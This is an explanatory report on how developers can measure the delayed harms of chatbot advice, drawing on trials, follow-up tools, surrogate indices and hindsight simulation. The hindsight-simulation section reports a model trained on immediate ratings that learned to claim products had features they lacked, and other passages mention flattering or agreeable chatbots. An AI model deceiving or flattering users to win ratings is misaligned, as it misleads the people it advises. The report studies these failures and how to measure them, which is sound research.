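Other experiments found lasting benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test unaided. The AI group scored higher immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI also enjoyed learning more, so enjoyment and better later results went together in this experiment.

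AI tutoring has also matched or beaten good teaching in the short run. In undergraduate physics, a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on British classrooms where human tutors checked an AI's messages before students saw them. This combination was as effective as human tutors alone at helping students correct misconceptions. The researchers recommend following students for several months to see whether the gains last.

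The effect on learning therefore seems to depend on whether the AI explains the work or does it for the student. A student who asks for the answer and gets it may be satisfied with either kind of assistant until they take the exam.

### Medical and financial decisions

In studies of medical advice, researchers have mostly measured whether people choose the right next step. In a randomised trial described by the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors. One scenario involved a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another involved a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Those who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their own judgment or ordinary sources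 such as an online search.

The chatbots had done well on standard medical tests, but much of the difficulty arose in their conversations with participants. Participants often did not know which details to give, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. The answers often mixed good and bad suggestions that participants struggled to tell apart, which is the basic credence problem.

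Doctors had written the scenarios, so the researchers could mark a decision as wrong without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But nobody in the trial was ill, so the trial cannot show how often a wrong decision leads to lasting damage. Some people who should see a doctor will recover anyway, and others will go when their symptoms get worse. The trial also found that chatbots had no advantage over ordinary sources, but this does not mean that chatbots made people's decisions worse.

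The evidence on financial advice is more encouraging. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a simulation by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues. They asked 1,000 people to write questions for an AI financial adviser. They then created virtual people with different incomes, savings and jobs, and sent the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of these virtual people from age 22 to 90. Each answer became a decision about spending, saving or investing, and random events such as a loss of income affected what happened next.

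The virtual people who followed the advice came closer than real households do to what standard economic models recommend. They saved more while working, spread their money across diversified stock funds and moved towards safer assets as they aged. The chatbots also raised matters that users had overlooked. Only 6 percent of people mentioned liquidity (money they could get at quickly), but the chatbots mentioned it in 83 percent of their answers. These potential benefits are large, but a user rating the answer on the day they received it would not be able to see them, just as they would not be able to see a delayed harm.

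The advice also adjusted spending poorly after a loss of income and recommended drawing down too little of people's savings in retirement. Its quality depended on who had written the question. With income and investment returns held equal, questions from people with low financial literacy led to 4.11 percent less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy, a difference of nearly $50,000. Questions written by women led to 4.10 percent less wealth than questions written by men, largely because the chatbots recommended fewer shares. About two thirds of this gap came from how the questions were worded, and the rest came from the chatbots giving different advice because of the user's gender.

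Like an investor in the worse index fund, a real saver might never notice such a shortfall. The researchers could calculate it because they simulated the same life with both sets of questions. Their result depends on the simulated economy and on people following every answer. Ending up with less money is also not always worse, since holding fewer shares means taking less risk.

### How large is the delayed harm?

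None of these studies gives the probability needed in the headache example, that following a piece of advice leads to a serious loss later. The 22 people in the British trial would have seen a reply that looked harmful, but nobody knows how many would have followed it or how much harm it would have done them. The Claude figures count conversations, and one user may account for many of them. The Pearl.com survey misses any financial loss that people did not notice.

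The experiments also measured a narrow set of outcomes. Outside education, none followed people for longer than three weeks, and they recorded mainly feelings and intentions. They did not use medical records, tax bills or bank balances, or reports from the friends, partners or tenants whom the advice might have harmed.

A trial that looked for rare losses would have to be very large. Suppose 1 percent of people suffer a serious loss each year without AI advice, and following it raises this to 1.1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each of two groups. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean that 100,000 more people suffered a serious loss every year. Detecting a chatbot that prevented as many losses would take a trial of about the same size.

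Developers have enough users for such a study, but they usually have only the conversations. Hospitals, banks and tax offices have records of what happened to people afterwards but, as in the bromide case, they have no record of the advice those people followed.

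## Can developers collect feedback after the outcome is known?

Developers can ask users later what happened. This may be enough for many late outcomes, such as a higher premium that arrives as a bill. But when a user can't tell whether the advice caused an outcome, their second opinion is hardly better informed than their first. To measure such outcomes, a developer has to compare large groups of people who received different versions of the model.

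### Asking twice

Outcome follow-up means collecting information on what happened after someone did or did not act on advice. A developer could do it in six steps:

1. Choose conversations that could have serious consequences, such as those about medicines or pensions.
2. Ask for a rating straight away.
3. Wait until the outcome should be known, or watch for a sign of it.
4. Ask what the user did, what happened and how they would rate the advice now.
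5. Store the reply with the original conversation and the exact version of the model.
6. Use the replies to compare versions or to train the next one.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE that covers much of this procedure, though it does not train a model. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the extension checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, the user gets a short form for rating the answer. The extension then scans the emails the user opens in Gmail for one on the same topic with similar wording. When it finds a match, it shows the user the old conversation and a second form for reporting whether the advice influenced their decision and whether they would rate it differently now. Someone who had asked about cheap destinations might get this second form when they open the booking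 confirmation.

An email only suggests that something has happened, and some outcomes never produce one. The matching rule links an email to a conversation only if the number of distinct words they share is more than half the number that appear in either. A confirmation with 50 distinct words could not match a conversation with 300, even if the conversation contained all 50.

Eight people, all under 35, used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained a second rating for 71 of them (39 percent) after an average of 44 hours. The table shows how the ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real change.

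| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most of the changes were unfavourable to the chatbots, but only the fall in trust passed the usual threshold of 0.05. With five independent tests, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one would pass by luck. Clarity did not pass even though 29 ratings fell and none rose, probably because the test counted each person once. This is sensible, because one disappointed user can lower a dozen ratings.

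The study shows that a developer can collect second ratings during ordinary use, and that some people change their minds within two days. It provides almost no evidence about serious delayed harm, because about 69 percent of the conversations concerned homework and none of the nine topics was medicine, tax or pensions. The researchers also did not check the second ratings against any objective result, so a user may have marked down good advice after bad luck.

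The participants' accounts are more informative than the averages. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. If no colleague had known this, the participant would have had no reason to change the rating. Another participant raised two ratings after reading research papers on the subject. A third said that answering the same questions repeatedly had made the chatbot's tendency to agree more noticeable, so the follow-up itself can change how people judge advice.

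### Following patients in Nairobi

A much larger project followed patients at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger that the clinician must look at before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

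Clinicians rated about an eighth of the tool's messages, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were thumbs-up. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

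The calls also produced a result that credence-goods theory predicts. Patients who had received medicines that the reviewing doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to have sought care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate medicines (12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who got the medicines they wanted felt well looked after, whether or not they needed them. A developer who treated not going elsewhere as a sign of good care would therefore have rewarded inappropriate prescriptions. The researchers thought of this comparison only after collecting the data, and the two groups may have had different illnesses, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between clinicians.

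A stricter trial in the same clinics began that April. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled about 9,700 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. Neither the research assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had been assigned AI Consult.

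Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other, so the gap between these raw figures partly reflects differences between clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The panel had rated the AI group's treatment plans as clearly better. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

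Better plans may have made no difference to patients, or the benefits may have been too small or too slow to detect in two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool prompted one clinician, Njeri, to listen to an infant's heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day the child would have gone home. A child sent home with an undetected defect might well seem healthy on day 14, and a caller would then record a success.

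### Why the developer has to assign versions at random

Suppose a developer finds that 2 percent of the people who asked about a headache were in hospital within three months. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have ended up there anyway. Finding out requires a comparison group, as the British advice trial showed. Last year's users cannot serve as that group, because the users, their questions and the illnesses going round have all changed.

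The developer can instead assign each user at random to the old or the new version and ask both groups the same questions later. Age, illness and luck will then be spread about evenly between the groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version. A woman whose illness was diagnosed late only has to report whether she is ill, even if she can't tell whether different advice would have helped her. If more women are ill in one group than chance would explain, that group's version is doing harm. Random assignment can therefore measure outcomes across a group even when no individual can trace their own outcome to the advice, provided that somebody records the outcomes.

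The developer should ask about something the user knows, such as "Have you stayed in hospital since March?", rather than "Was the advice good?", which invites a guess. It should also count everyone assigned to a version of the model, including those who ignored its advice, because people who follow advice differ from people who don't. It should choose which conversations to follow up using only the user's first message, before the model replies. If it used the whole conversation, it might miss the cases where a version did the most harm by never mentioning a danger.

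The comparison measures only the difference between versions. If both versions advise users like Suzy to claim their pensions at 63, both groups lose the same amount and the test shows no difference. Detecting that loss would require a third group that received better advice or none.

Technology companies already know how to run such tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. OpenAI's user test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not record what happened to people afterwards.

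### How many people it takes

To compare two versions, a developer needs roughly this many completed follow-ups in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who suffer the harm under the old and the new version. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.0247, or about 0.193. Dividing by 0.005 squared gives about 7,700.

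The table's last column assumes that 39 percent of people complete the follow-up, the same as the share of conversations for which BITE obtained a second rating.

| Harm under old and new version | Completed follow-ups per group | People to contact per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 5,900 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.015% | 785,000 | 2 million |

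Detecting a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many people, if the new version raises it by the same proportion. The largest developers have enough users for most of these numbers. Two groups of 200,000 would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. A hospital or a small company has far fewer users. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. By the formula, this takes about 4,600 patients in total, but they planned for 9,000 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and some patients would drop out. A later calculation showed that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital stays and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

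Choosing the right conversations to follow up matters even more than having many users. Suppose the new version raises the rate of harm from 1 to 1.5 percent, but only among the tenth of users who ask about medicines. Across all users, the rate rises from 1 to 1.05 percent, and the developer would need about 640,000 completed follow-ups per group to detect the increase. If it follows up only the users who asked about medicines, it needs 7,700 per group.

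### People who do not answer

As the headache example showed, a larger sample does not help if harmed users are less likely to reply. In the first Nairobi study, about 61 percent of patients did not respond to the eight-day call. The response rates in the two groups were almost identical, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias. Among patients who answered, those in the AI group were half a percentage point less likely to feel unwell. If, among patients who did not answer, those in the AI group were only 0.3 points more likely to feel unwell than those in the other group, the overall difference would disappear.

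The later trial lost contact with fewer than 1 percent of its patients. Its research assistants called every day until they reached someone, and the researchers had excluded people who would not or could not take calls. A chatbot developer could copy both methods with a few thousand volunteers, but the result would then apply to people willing to take calls about their health, who may be more careful with advice than the average user. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar bias in short experiments, which include too many heavy users and miss anyone who does not visit during the test.

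Follow-up also requires information that many users would rather keep private. BITE stores the user's browsing history on their own computer and, when the second form appears, asks permission to share only the part between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People with something embarrassing to report, such as a debt or a failed relationship, may be the most likely to refuse.

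Hospital or tax records would avoid both forgotten answers and missed calls. But users would have to let the developer link their conversations to those records, and outsiders would need access to the linked data to check the developer's conclusions. Asking for consent before assigning the versions at least keeps the comparison fair, because people who refuse are then missing from both groups.

### Using early results to predict late ones

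Nobody wants to wait twenty years to find out whether a chatbot gives good pension advice. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate a long-term effect from early results. It uses two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records which treatment people received and their early results. The second, often an older set of records, links the same kind of early results to the late outcome, without needing to say who was treated. The researcher uses the second set to predict the late outcome from the early results, then applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment:

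$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S) \mid \text{new version}] - E[\mu(S) \mid \text{old version}]$$

S stands for the early results, and μ(S) is the average late outcome among people in the records who had those results. In practice, the prediction also uses background information such as age.

Suppose the early result is whether someone with a new headache sees a doctor within two weeks. In this invented example, medical records show that serious loss later occurs in 1 percent of people who see a doctor in that time and 5 percent of those who don't. The old version of a chatbot gets 40 percent of users to a doctor, and the new version gets only 30 percent, so the predicted rate of serious loss rises from 3.4 to 3.8 percent. Detecting that rise would take about 34,000 people per group, but detecting the drop in doctor visits would take only about 350.

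Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early results there and records from three other sites. The first six quarters of data were enough to come close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years.

The method depends on three assumptions. The first is a fair comparison between the groups, which random assignment provides. The second, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results. This assumption would fail if the new version also persuaded people who saw a doctor to play down their symptoms. The third, called comparability, is that the early results predict the same late outcome among chatbot users as among the people in the records.

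Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early result. People who see a doctor promptly may also take their medicines more reliably, so the gap between 1 and 5 percent would overstate the visit's own effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

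Developers cannot use the two data sets to check whether surrogacy holds, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several completed studies. Building such a library for AI advice would first require some trials that ran to the end. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop similarly concluded that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a short-term measure and that nothing can replace them.

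An early measure that predicts well can stop doing so once a developer trains a model to improve it. If training rewarded doctor's visits, the chatbot might learn to send everyone with a headache to a doctor. If 90 percent of users went, the formula would predict a loss rate of only 1.4 percent. But most of the extra patients would have harmless headaches, so their visits would prevent little and would make other patients wait longer. This overtreatment would show up as an improvement in the index. In a simpler example from the workshop, a company finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The early number goes up, but it no longer predicts the later one.

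### Return visits

The easiest early measure for companies to collect is whether the user comes back. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or song, have relied on it for years. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system trained directly on how often people reopened an app. The signal usually arrived within hours, far sooner than most consequences of advice.

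Short tests of such systems usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. The exceptions mostly involved quality, prices or aggressive attempts to make money. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

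Advice resembles these exceptions because users have trouble judging its quality. A worse answer may at first lead to more questions, as it did at Bing. Advice also differs from Netflix in a way that the 95 percent figure does not capture. Netflix wants to know whether people will keep using Netflix, so early and late visits measure the same kind of thing, but a user's health or savings may have no connection with visits. Suzy could consult the chatbot every week for twenty years without learning that she claimed her pension too early. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) adds that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

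### Turning outcomes into training

Follow-up is easier to use for testing a model than for training it. A test only has to show which version did better overall. To train a model, the developer has to work out which answers to encourage, and a user may have had a hundred conversations before something went wrong. If only one was harmful, penalizing them all equally also penalizes ninety-nine harmless ones. BITE reduces this problem by linking an email to one earlier conversation on the same topic, but a poor pension decision could result from several conversations over a year.

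Ordinary preference feedback also compares two answers to the same question, but once a user follows one answer, nobody learns how the other would have turned out. The single result depends partly on luck, so the developer has to average over many similar cases, which may be scarce. At a harm rate of 1 percent, 7,700 follow-ups include only about 77 harmed people, whose problems may have little in common.

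Recommender systems offer a partial solution. Spotify could need weeks to fully measure whether a recommendation had succeeded. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas (2023) predicted the final result from the data available so far and updated the prediction as more arrived. This worked better than either relying on early signals alone or waiting for the full result. A developer could similarly update its estimate of whether advice helped, for example as the user sees a doctor, gets a diagnosis and recovers. It would still need enough completed cases to learn what each stage predicts.

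The developer may have retired the model by the time the outcome is known. The trial in Nairobi tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues advise readers to treat them as a benchmark for their time, since newer models are likely to perform differently. A two-year study of Medicare premiums would probably end long after the developer had retired both versions. The developer could keep a small group of users on the old version, but this becomes hard to justify if the new one is safer. If the developer updates the model during the study, the result covers several versions, and nobody can tell which one caused the harm.

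Findings about the advice itself stay useful for longer. If a follow-up shows that people paid higher premiums because a chatbot never mentioned Medicare, the developer can ask every later model the same question and check whether it mentions Medicare.

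## Can simulated outcomes or professional graders replace the wait?

A developer that cannot wait for the outcome can simulate what happens to the user and show the result to the rater, or ask professionals to list what good advice should contain and grade answers against that list. Both methods are fast enough to use in training, but they depend on someone already understanding how such advice tends to turn out.

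### Rating a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). It trains a model on hindsight feedback, meaning ratings that people or language models give after seeing a real or simulated outcome. It has five steps:

1. A user asks the chatbot for advice, such as which television to buy.
2. The user, who may be a real person or a language model playing one, decides what to do.
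3. Another model, the world model, generates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
4. An evaluator, again a person or a language model, considers both the conversation and the outcome and rates the advice.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings, as in ordinary RLHF.

The developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so nothing the chatbot writes can make the forecast more optimistic. Even an inaccurate forecast can then favour the right answer. In the headache example, the true risk is 5 percent, and the world model would only have to put it above 1 percent.

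This protection is incomplete. The chatbot can't change the forecast for a given action, but it can influence which action the user takes. If the world model underestimates the danger of a supplement, training will favour answers that persuade people to take it. The evaluator also still reads the conversation, so a confident explanation can raise the rating when the simulated outcome doesn't contradict it.

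### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products. The customer could not see the features but required one of them, such as 8K resolution. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the customer, the world model and the evaluator, so no human rated anything during training.

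When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a customer score of 0.18. The researchers then used Llama-2-7B itself as the world model. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but the customer score was still 0.12. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while making the customers' results worse.

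Next, 200 people shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
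| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer comparing the two versions on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. For the version trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate with how well the purchase turned out.

The language model seems to have been a realistic stand-in for human raters in this task. In all ten scenarios, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and its actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 80 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in nine.

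### From televisions to pensions

Most advice is harder to judge than the advice in this study. The participants knew exactly what they needed, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. The missing feature was a delayed outcome, but the delay was only a few minutes, and participants could easily trace the problem to what the chatbot had told them.

One failure that Liang and colleagues describe is closer to the problem with credence goods. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which they had trained on hindsight ratings, said that only one model met the requirement, at $950. Another model with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one, and its racks were indeed adjustable, so the outcome gave no sign of a problem. This is overtreatment, like replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment.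 Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to "partial hindsight", in which the evaluator learns about the chosen product but not the others.

In a simulation, the developer can run the same life twice, once with each piece of advice, and compare the outcomes. This is the main advantage over following up real users. In Suzy's case, the world model could draw her spouse's age and health from population statistics and apply the published pension and Medicare rules. It could then show the evaluator what she would have received by claiming at 63 and by waiting. An answer given without asking about the spouse would do badly in many of these simulated marriages. Liang and colleagues did not test anything this complicated, and they expect simple simulations to struggle with long chains of cause and effect.

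The pension simulation would be possible because the rules are public and actuaries know roughly how long people live. A world model built from medical texts could probably predict bromide poisoning because the relevant facts are also known. But if two new medicines are dangerous together and no doctor has noticed, the simulated patient who takes both will recover, and the evaluator will reward the advice to combine them.

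### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users can also behave unrealistically. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating the Oxford trial of medical scenarios with language models playing patients who had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients chose the right next step 57 percent of the time, while real people using the same chatbots did so at most 44 percent of the time. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent for real people.

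The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult, so a developer could not simply correct for a constant gap. Their success at choosing the next step was only weakly related to real people's, and their success at naming conditions was not related at all. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did.

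In 16 of the 30 human conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out some of the necessary information. Elsewhere in the study, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may imitate patients better. Shoppers were also easier to imitate, because they had one requirement and four choices. A developer simulating medical advice would still need real people to check whether its simulated users were realistic.

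Some newer methods simulate users in more detail but stop at the end of the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users on hidden ratings and thoughts as well as messages. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant learns to predict how the user will reply to a draft, and a simulated user replies to the drafts that the real user never sees. This makes it possible to compare responses to seen and unseen drafts, but only for the next message. A user relieved by the reassuring answer would presumably send a grateful reply in either system.

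*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) uses results, but for advice to AI agents. A teacher model is given an agent's failed attempt and the correct answer, then writes the advice that would have helped most. A smaller model is trained to give that advice without access to the answer. To do the same for people, the teacher would need the right advice for each case, which the developer lacks when the outcome cannot be attributed to the advice.

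### Grading against written criteria

Professionals can help grade an answer without simulating its outcome. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria an answer meets. A criterion for the headache conversation might be that the answer asks whether the pain came on suddenly. As with the clinicians' yes-or-no questions about psychosis, the grader only has to recognise what the answer contains.

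Written criteria can also cover facts the user never mentioned. For Suzy's question, the criteria could include a point for asking about her spouse's health. A grader would then notice if the response didn't ask, even though nothing in the conversation hinted at a problem.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of their judgments and found that the graders were split in 22.5 percent of cases. The physicians said yes 77 percent of the time. Two people saying yes that often at random would disagree in about 35 percent of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin. They disagreed most about whether an answer had sought enough context (30 percent) and about emergency referrals (26 percent). Both matter for delayed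 harm, and the point for asking about Suzy's spouse would fall under seeking context.

Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because most of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so developers could reduce it by writing clearer cases. The physicians agreed just as often on questions with no settled medical answer. They can evidently agree on what a good answer should contain without knowing how the patient will fare.

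An AI grader does not remove this limit. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. It can therefore replace another physician as a grader, but its grades are subject to the same uncertainty about the patient.

Developers can also use such criteria as training rewards. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites work by Gunjal and colleagues in which training on criteria improved a model's HealthBench results substantially more than training on overall ratings. The result shows that models can learn to satisfy written criteria, but HealthBench cannot show whether patients benefit.

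A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. It adjusts scores for answer length, which can influence automated grading (*InclusionMed*, 2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The doctors' answers scored 43.7 out of 100 (*MDIA*, 2026). This low score may mean that the criteria partly reward thorough writing, which is only one part of treating patients. *MDIA* also warns that these tests cannot replace studies of real outcomes, and that a company testing its own models may have a conflict of interest.

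### Do better grades mean healthier patients?

A chatbot's medical exam scores are a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it. Bean and colleagues gave the three models in their study 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it gave the right answer.

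Written criteria for whole conversations may predict results better than exam questions do. The closest evidence comes from clinics where experts graded notes about real patients. In both Nairobi studies, AI Consult improved the grades experts gave, but patients' results did not clearly change. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits, and its grades showed a 22 percent drop in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' grades. Agweyu and colleagues detected no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in diagnosis of high blood pressure.

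*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patients and graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54 percent.

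The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The researchers also used GPT-5 to judge harm. Its ratings showed only a small reduction, which could be due to chance, although they put harm as much more common than the physicians' ratings did.

Academic doctors who reviewed the records of 59 of these patients chose the revised plan as the less harmful one more often than the original, by 25 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians leaned towards the original plan by 7 points, which could be chance.

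Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. They missed about as many real cases as before.

The tests covered only those three conditions, but much of the disagreement between the doctors seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, according to Abaluck and colleagues. The model had recommended extra care for these patients, and the academic doctors expected that care to do more good than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have had a better idea of which patients would keep up the treatment. The study could not show who was right because, for ethical reasons, every patient received the on-site physician's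 treatment rather than the health worker's plan.

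## Does reputation punish advice that goes wrong slowly?

A mechanic who ruins an engine may lose the driver's business for years, which gives mechanics a reason to do good work even when nobody inspects it. AI developers could have the same reason, since their users can switch to a rival in seconds. But in the 2011 laboratory experiment, letting customers recognise sellers did not reduce undertreatment, even though customers learned their payoff in the same round. Someone who follows pension advice may wait decades to learn the result.

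### What delay does to the penalty

Suppose an adviser can make a one-off gain by giving bad advice. Customers discover it with probability q, T months later, and from then on the adviser loses a profit of v every month. The adviser counts profit a month away as worth d times the same profit today. Bad advice then does not pay if

$$\text{gain} < q \times d^{\,T} \times \frac{v}{1-d}$$

The fraction is the value of losing v every month forever, and multiplying by d to the power T reduces it because the losses begin only after T months. The table shows the largest gain that this threat can deter when d is 0.95, q is 0.5 and v is 1.

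| Delay before customers find out | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 0.46 |
| 20 years | 0.00005 |

An adviser tempted by a gain of 5 would behave well if the failure came out within a year, but not if it took two. These figures assume an impatient adviser, who values profit a year away at 54 percent of its full amount. With a d of 0.99, the threat would still deter gains of up to 39 when the failure took two years to come out. But patience makes no difference if q is zero. Suzy will probably never discover that she claimed her pension at the wrong age, so no adviser has to fear her reaction.

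The reputation also has to last until the failure is discovered. Suppose users judge each model version separately, and the developer retires this version after 18 months. A failure discovered after a year then costs the developer only six months of profit, and the largest gain that reputation can deter falls from 5.4 to 1.4. A failure discovered after two years costs the developer nothing, because the version has already been retired.

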